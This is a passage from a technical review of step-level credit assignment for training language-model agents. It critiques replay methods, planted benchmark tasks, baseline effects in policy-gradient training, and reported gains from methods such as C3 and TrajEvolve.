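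It is also unclear how much randomness the replays share. Li and colleagues explain their results under noise by saying that noise common to both runs cancels. In their simplest example, the return is 100U + X, where U is a coin flip and X is the action, and keeping U fixed shows that X is worth exactly 1. But the published algorithm draws new randomness as soon as an action differs from the record, so changing X would also redraw U.

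This matters on the luck branch. If the coin flip follows the last action, the published algorithm gives that idle action about +0.19 in a winning run and −0.19 in a losing one. These average to zero, but the credit in any single run still reflects luck. Mahale's version of replay, which keeps all later luck the same, would give zero in both. The perfect result on the Fork is also hard to explain if changing the first action replaced all the later noise, so the experiments may have kept more of the randomness fixed than the published algorithm does.

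The Combinatorial Lock tests how methods handle delayed rewards and tempting shortcuts. The agent has to make up to 25 correct choices in a row to earn a reward of 1, and at every point it can take a shortcut that earns about half as much. All methods began with one recorded success. Every older method collapsed by 15 steps, and only the new credit method combined with a system for replaying important trajectories scaled beyond 10. Neither part was enough without the other, so the result can't be attributed to the credit method alone. The task also can't show whether a method gives idle steps zero credit, because every step on the correct path matters.

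DoorKey is a smaller version of the key-to-door tasks, without the long distraction. In a 5 × 5 grid, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal, which takes 13 steps. Li and colleagues calculated the credits with 4,096 replays. Picking up the key earned no reward, but it got about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later. When credit was measured against a random agent, nearly every step got a similar amount. When it was measured against an agent that heads straight for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost none, because that agent would have taken them too. So even in a task whose important steps are known, which steps count as idle depends on the reference agent.

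### Planted decisions for agents

*Causal Agent Replay* includes the three-step test mentioned earlier, in which Shah's rule, which chooses the latest step with an effect, correctly picked the middle step. The test would be stronger if the position of the pivotal step varied, since a tool that always picked the middle step would pass the current version. Giving the third step a small chance of rescuing the run would also test the rule where it is weakest.

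Chenchen Zhang proposes a set of benchmark tasks for credit methods that includes controlled bifurcation tasks, which split at a known decision. For example, a coding agent might have to choose between two modules that could contain a bug. Suppose it chooses the right module 60% of the time, then succeeds 90% of the time after the right choice and 10% after the wrong one. Its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the right choice raises that chance by 0.32 and the wrong one lowers it by 0.48. The designer can measure these rates once by running thousands of continuations, then publish them so that others can check whether a method gives each choice the right amount of credit, as well as whether it ranks the choices correctly.

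A useful control is a twin task in which both modules contain the same bug and fixing either one is enough. The agent's choice of which module to fix looks the same in the transcript as in the original task, but here it doesn't affect the outcome. A judge that gives the choice equal credit in both tasks is responding to how it looks.

### What a pass shows

Failure on a planted task is easy to interpret if the task and the method use the same definition of credit. If a method can't find one cause among 100 simple choices, there is little reason to trust it on a software project. Success is weaker evidence about how a method will perform on such projects, because planted tasks are usually short and their causes are easy to isolate.

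The replay method of Li and colleagues can reuse recorded events when a run that takes a different action returns to a recorded state. This happens easily in DoorKey, a small grid with 400 possible states. It almost never happens with a language model, because the model's state includes its whole message history and a redrawn message will almost always differ at least in wording.

In the successful locked-room run, the published algorithm would give 0.25 to rereading the task, 0.25 to taking the key, 0.05 to the second look and 0.05 to unlocking the door. Rereading the task has no effect on the outcome, but it gets as much credit as taking the key because redrawing that step also redraws every step after it. The average credit for rereading is still zero across successful and failed runs, but a developer looking at one successful run would wrongly conclude that rereading helped.

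Planted tasks can include more of the difficulties that make agent work hard. Chenchen Zhang lists six difficulties and counts how many of 42 credit methods are explicitly designed to address each. The last column of the table gives a possible way to build each difficulty into a task with a known answer.

| Difficulty | Methods that address it | A way to plant it |
|---|---|---|
| The same text can lead to different results | 24 | Use identical transcripts with different files on disk |
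| The log omits something that matters | 10 | Let a hidden setting decide which action works |
| The tester can't replay the run exactly | 19 | Add a tool that fails at random |
| Steps are of different kinds | 20 | Make a tool call pivotal in some tasks and a message in others |
| Nobody can check a step by itself | 32 | Make the value of a search depend on what it returns |
| Agents affect each other | 7 | Add a second agent that plans from the first one's message |

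Adding these one at a time to a task that a method already passes would show which of them causes it to fail.

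## Whether more faithful credit helps recovery and training

Step credit is mainly used to choose where to restart a failed run and to train the agent. Running thousands of continuations to test faithfulness is worthwhile for these uses only if credit that does well on the test also helps more failed runs recover or produces a better agent. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that such credit will produce a better agent when used for training.

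### Credit that looks wrong and trains well

In policy-gradient training, an action with credit c contributes c × ∇ log π(a | h) to the update. Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after history h, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Suppose a method adds an amount b(h), called a baseline, to the credit of whatever the agent does after h. The baseline may depend on the history but not on the action. On average, it changes the update by

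Σₐ π(a | h) b(h) ∇ log π(a | h) = b(h) ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = b(h) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Raising the credit of every possible action by the same amount favours none of them.

A baseline can still change how the steps of a trajectory rank. In the successful locked-room run, the key contributes 0.4 and the door 0.2. Adding 0.3 to the credit of anything the agent does at the door raises the credit for unlocking it to 0.5, above the key's 0.4. The table shows the gradient with respect to a single number, the agent's log-odds of unlocking the door when it has the key.

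| Action at the door | Probability | Gradient | Measured contribution | Credit with 0.3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks it | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Gets it wrong | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Average update | | | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation of the update | | | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The credit that ranks the steps wrongly is better for training here because it gives the same average update with half the noise. Adding 0.6 instead of 0.3 would remove all the noise at this step.

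This result holds only for errors that don't depend on the action. An error that favours one action over another at the same point changes what the agent learns, as in the earlier example, where an analyser's choice of comparisons pushed an agent towards the worse action. A faithfulness test is therefore more informative about training if it ranks alternative actions at one point than if it ranks the steps of a trajectory. The result also fails if the trainer discards steps with low credit, because the baseline then affects which steps the agent learns from.

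Baselines can also harm recovery. Subtracting 0.5 from every credit at the door does not change the average update. But in a run that failed because the agent left the key behind, the door ends up with a credit of −0.5 and the key with −0.4, so a developer who restarts from the most blamed step would restart at the door, after the mistake.

### Choosing where to restart a failed run

In the revised ALFWorld audit, Haiyue Zhang tested whether credit can guide recovery. Zhang chose positions in 30 failed runs using either the agent's confidence or implicit credit, and branched there to a different action. This raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over re-running the agent's own action at the same positions. The gain over branching at random positions was only 3.33 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 30 runs.

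The first comparison shows that trying something different works better than repeating the same action. This is little evidence for the scores, since a failing agent may benefit from a change of course at many points. Branching at random positions also gives that benefit, so the second comparison isolates the effect of using the score to choose the position. By subtraction, branching at random positions did 5.21 points better than repeating the action at the chosen ones, so about three-fifths of the 8.54-point difference did not depend on the score.

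The unresolved 3.33-point difference doesn't show that the scores are useless for recovery. But it gives little reason to expect much from them, since neither signal did better than chance at picking out the steps that mattered in the first version of the audit.

Random positions are an imperfect control. Here are the chances of success after restarting the locked-room run in which the agent left the key behind at step 2.

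| Restart at | Same action again | Different action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, rereads the task | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Step 2, leaves the key | 0 | 0.8 |
| Step 3, looks around | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4, tries the door | 0 | 0 |

Branching at a random step succeeds 30% of the time on average. A score that always selected step 1 would appear to beat chance, because branching there succeeds 40% of the time. But step 1 is idle, and the higher rate comes only from letting the agent make the later decisions again. The comparison with the same action shows no gain at step 1. A tester therefore needs to compare against both a random step and the same action, and it would help to draw the random steps from equally early parts of the run.

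*REFLECT* uses replay to improve the diagnosis itself. It looks for errors in silent failures, where the agent reaches a wrong result without an obvious breakdown. It picks out a step as the likely error, replays the run with a patch based on that diagnosis, and checks whether the outcome flips. It then uses a verified flip as evidence to revise its choice of step. On four benchmarks of multi-hop reasoning, it located errors more accurately than the other methods using the same auditing model, and its gains were largest on structured tool use.

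This suggests that a replay can supply information that a model misses when it only reads the trace. But a method that locates labelled errors may not rescue more runs, and a flip is imperfect evidence of where the error was. In the locked room, a patch at step 1 that reminds the agent to take the key would rescue the run, even though the mistake came at step 2. Inserting the same patch at other steps would show whether its position mattered. Re-running without the patch, like Canale and Soulis's placebo, would show how often the agent recovers by luck.

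### When sparser credit means less training

The first version of the audit also included a seven-arm training experiment, specified in advance. No arm reliably did better than the untrained model. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 11.8 percentage points or more, so it would usually have missed a gain of five points. It is good evidence against a very large benefit from the credit rules it tested, but little evidence either way about gains of ordinary size.

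Zhang's more useful finding is that the number of updates each model received accounted for the apparent differences between credit rules. Some rules give a usable signal to few steps, so they leave fewer training examples and the optimizer makes fewer updates. The number of updates differed about tenfold between arms.

Suppose a trainer collects 2,000 steps and uses 100 for each update. A rule that credits every step gives 20 updates, while one that credits a tenth of them gives 2. The second model stays closer to the untrained one, however well the rule chose its steps. If training is harmful, the sparse rule will look safer. Zhang therefore recommends matching the effective sample size before comparing credit rules. In this example, the trainer could keep a random 200 of the steps that the first rule credits, so that both models get 2 updates. That would compare the rules fairly, but after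 so few updates both models might be too close to the untrained one to differ measurably. Collecting more runs for the sparse rule avoids this, though it takes more compute and gives that rule a wider range of tasks to learn from.

The revised audit has a training pilot of six updates, while Wen and colleagues trained their agents for 150 iterations. Six updates are enough to test whether a training setup works, but too few to show which credit rule eventually produces a better agent.

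### Spreading credit or aiming it

In the preprint *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that how many steps receive credit matters more than which steps receive it. They trained agents on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and a program checks the final state of a database. The main experiments used Qwen3-14B.

For each random seed, the untrained agent produced one batch of attempts, and every arm trained on that batch. The arms' data was therefore the same for the first policy update only, since each arm would then collect its own attempts. One arm used the usual reward of success or failure. The others used a partial reward, based on how many database fields the agent had set correctly, and differed in how they distributed the resulting credit. The table shows the average share of required field changes that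 each agent made correctly on new tasks.

| Training | Score | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 5 |
| Success or failure, same credit for every step | 0.484 | 5 |
| Partial reward, same credit for every step | 0.563 | 5 |
| Partial reward, credit only where the database improved | 0.510 | 5 |
| The same concentrated credit, moved to random steps | 0.513 | 4 |

Concentrating the credit on steps with visible progress was worse than giving it to every step, and moving the concentrated credit to random steps made no clear difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm came from concentrating the credit, and that which steps received it mattered less.

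They attribute this to coverage. In 98% of attempts, all the measured progress fell on a single step, the final write to the database. But success required five to eight tool calls in sequence, most of which only looked things up. An agent has to find an order before it can exchange it, and in every successful attempt the details in the final write came from earlier lookups. Those lookups didn't change the database, so they received no credit under the concentrated rule.

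The random arm is a valuable control because it keeps the amount and concentration of the credit and removes only the information about where progress happened. Without it, the concentrated arm's poor result could have looked like a failure to credit the right steps, which a better model of progress would fix. On these retail tasks, however, the 95% interval for the difference between the two concentrated arms ran from −0.07 to +0.10. This does not rule out an effect of choosing the right steps as large as the 0.053 lost by concentrating the credit.

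The result on BFCL V3, a benchmark of multi-turn function calling, is stronger. Over eight seeds, concentrating credit on the steps whose effects the checker could see lowered success by 3.6 percentage points compared with crediting every step. Concentrating it on random steps lowered success by 3.4 points. The interval for the difference between these two methods was within ±3.1 points. Targeting the steps with visible effects, rather than random ones, is therefore unlikely to offset the whole loss from concentrating credit, but it might offset most of it.

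Zhou and colleagues then directly varied the number of credited steps while keeping the total credit per attempt fixed. They used ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-using model from the Llama 3.1 family, with 20 seeds.

| Steps that share the credit | Success compared with sharing it among all steps |
|---|---|
| One | −4.8 points |
| About three, with effects the checker can see | −1.7 points |
| About three, chosen at random | −0.3 points |
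| All tool calls, about five or six | +1.0 points |

Success rose as more of the chain received credit, which supports the coverage account. The random row fits that account less well, because crediting three random steps worked about as well as crediting all of them.

Averaging may explain why. If an attempt has ten steps and one of them, chosen at random, gets all the credit, each step gets a tenth of it on average, as in an even split. Random credit is therefore uniform credit with added noise, which averages out over many attempts. Credit that always goes to the final write never reaches the lookups, however long training continues. The two methods can therefore do equally badly in the first update, with random credit doing better later. An experiment limited to one update can't test this.

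The size of the credit matters as well as how it is spread across steps. The standard uniform rule gives every step the attempt's full credit rather than a share of it. With ToolACE, dividing the credit among all the steps instead lowered success by 3.3 points. Part of uniform credit's lead in the earlier comparisons could therefore come from its larger total, although Zhou and colleagues limited the size of each update, which should have reduced this advantage.

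None of this tests credit based on measured contributions. Giving all the credit to the final write is unfaithful, because removing a lookup that the write depended on would also have made the attempt fail. Zhou and colleagues did try crediting the lookups that the reference solution required, using a smaller model and four seeds. They found no robust benefit but consider this result only suggestive, because they trained and evaluated those arms in separate runs.

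Uneven credit can still do well if it reaches the whole chain of steps. In another arm, each step got credit for the progress made from that point on, so the lookups before the final write also got credit when it succeeded. Over five seeds, success was 2.5 points higher than with an even split (95% interval −1.9 to +6.9) and 4.5 points higher than with credit concentrated on visible steps (0.3 to 8.7). In a simulated task where the designers knew which steps were necessary, aimed credit beat uniform credit only when the checker could verify about 80% of those steps separately. Zhou and colleagues estimate the corresponding share at 12 to 20% for the retail tasks and about 40% for BFCL V3.

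They limit their claim to agents that already succeed reasonably often, on tasks whose checker looks at the state of a database or similar system. The way credit was distributed had no visible effect on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which completed the necessary chain in only 24% of attempts. They could not measure the effect on the retail tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, which began with a 2% success rate on them.

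Their measurements are also noisy. Retesting the same four trained models on the same tasks changed their scores by between −0.042 and +0.159, so retesting alone could change an arm's score by about twice the largest difference between arms in the main retail comparison. The main comparisons avoid this problem by testing all arms together and comparing them seed by seed, but any comparison of a new credit rule with a published baseline score still has it.

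### What produced the gains from replay

Several methods that use executed replay reportedly train better agents. The coverage results suggest two checks on such claims. One is an equal-budget control, which gives the baseline the same number of attempts or amount of computation. The other is a control that shuffles the credit, because any gain that remains after shuffling came from something other than knowing which steps mattered.

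Chen and colleagues trained a team of two language models to solve mathematics problems, one writing a plan and the other a solution. Their replay method, C3, sampled two plans for each problem and four solutions for each plan, then scored every message by the results. They compared it with MAPPO, which uses a learned model to predict each message's value, and MAGRPO, which gives both messages the same score for the whole attempt. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, under two limits on message length.

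| Method | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Not reported | 88.5% |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0%, before training became unstable |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% |

Every method had the same budget of eight complete solutions per problem. Under the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because four solutions share each plan. More optimizer updates don't explain C3's lead either, because by the published settings it makes five for each batch of 128 problems while the other methods make eight. It makes fewer because it produces 10 messages per problem and they produce 16.

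But none of the three methods used shuffled credit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accurate values from the other effects of branching. C3 uses four solutions to the same plan, which changes the training data as well as the credit. Shuffling its scores among those solutions would leave the data unchanged and show how much the scores contributed.

The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. With 2,048 tokens, the untrained model outscored every model trained under the 512-token limit. Much of the 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO may therefore come from learning to finish a solution within 512 tokens. The lead shrank to about half a point under the longer limit, where Chen and colleagues trained one model per method instead of five.

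C3 outperforms MAGRPO, which is evidence that crediting individual decisions can work better than giving the whole attempt one score. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because C3 credits every message separately and there are only two messages.

Wen and colleagues report gains on longer tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method, TrajEvolve, reached 92.2% success in ALFWorld, compared with 78.1% for GRPO and 86.7% for GiGPO. GiGPO is a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, TrajEvolve reached 71.9%, compared with 58.3% for GRPO and 67.2% for GiGPO. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

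TrajEvolve uses its labels of necessary and redundant steps to assign credit, by adjusting rewards, and to edit old attempts into better training examples. The editing removes redundant steps, corrects badly formatted actions, and lets the agent try again from its first error. When Wen and colleagues removed each part in turn, performance fell more without the edited attempts than without the step credit. Adding the edited attempts to GRPO and GiGPO also improved those methods.

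All the methods trained for 150 iterations, but an iteration of TrajEvolve takes about 1.5 times as long as one of GRPO, so GRPO could have run for about 225 iterations in the same time. Wen and colleagues argue that extra iterations could not replace the edited attempts, because in their simplified model of training, attempts without redundant steps become exponentially rare as tasks get longer. Running GRPO for longer would test this more directly. TrajEvolve also had outside help, since the small model that labels failed attempts was first trained on about 2,000 successful attempts by a 14-billion-parameter model.

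The published comparison has no arm with shuffled labels. Such an arm would show whether the bonus for necessary steps and the removal of redundant ones from old attempts depend on labelling the right steps. It would not test the whole method, because TrajEvolve also lowers a successful attempt's reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps, and shuffling labels within the attempt leaves that share unchanged. This penalty could make agents more efficient even if they didn't learn from the labels which steps were redundant. In ALFWorld, TrajEvolve's successful attempts were shorter than GRPO's, averaging 7.9 steps compared with 11.3.

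With Meng's policy-conditioned method, training on paraphrases alone worked about as well as training on deletions, with about 75% success for each. This result shows most clearly why a shuffled arm is needed. Shuffling the same credit values among the steps would show how much of that success depends on crediting the right ones. The compute budget also matters, because scoring one step takes sixteen continuations with changed versions of it. A baseline could use that computation for sixteen more partial attempts at the task and learn directly from their outcomes.
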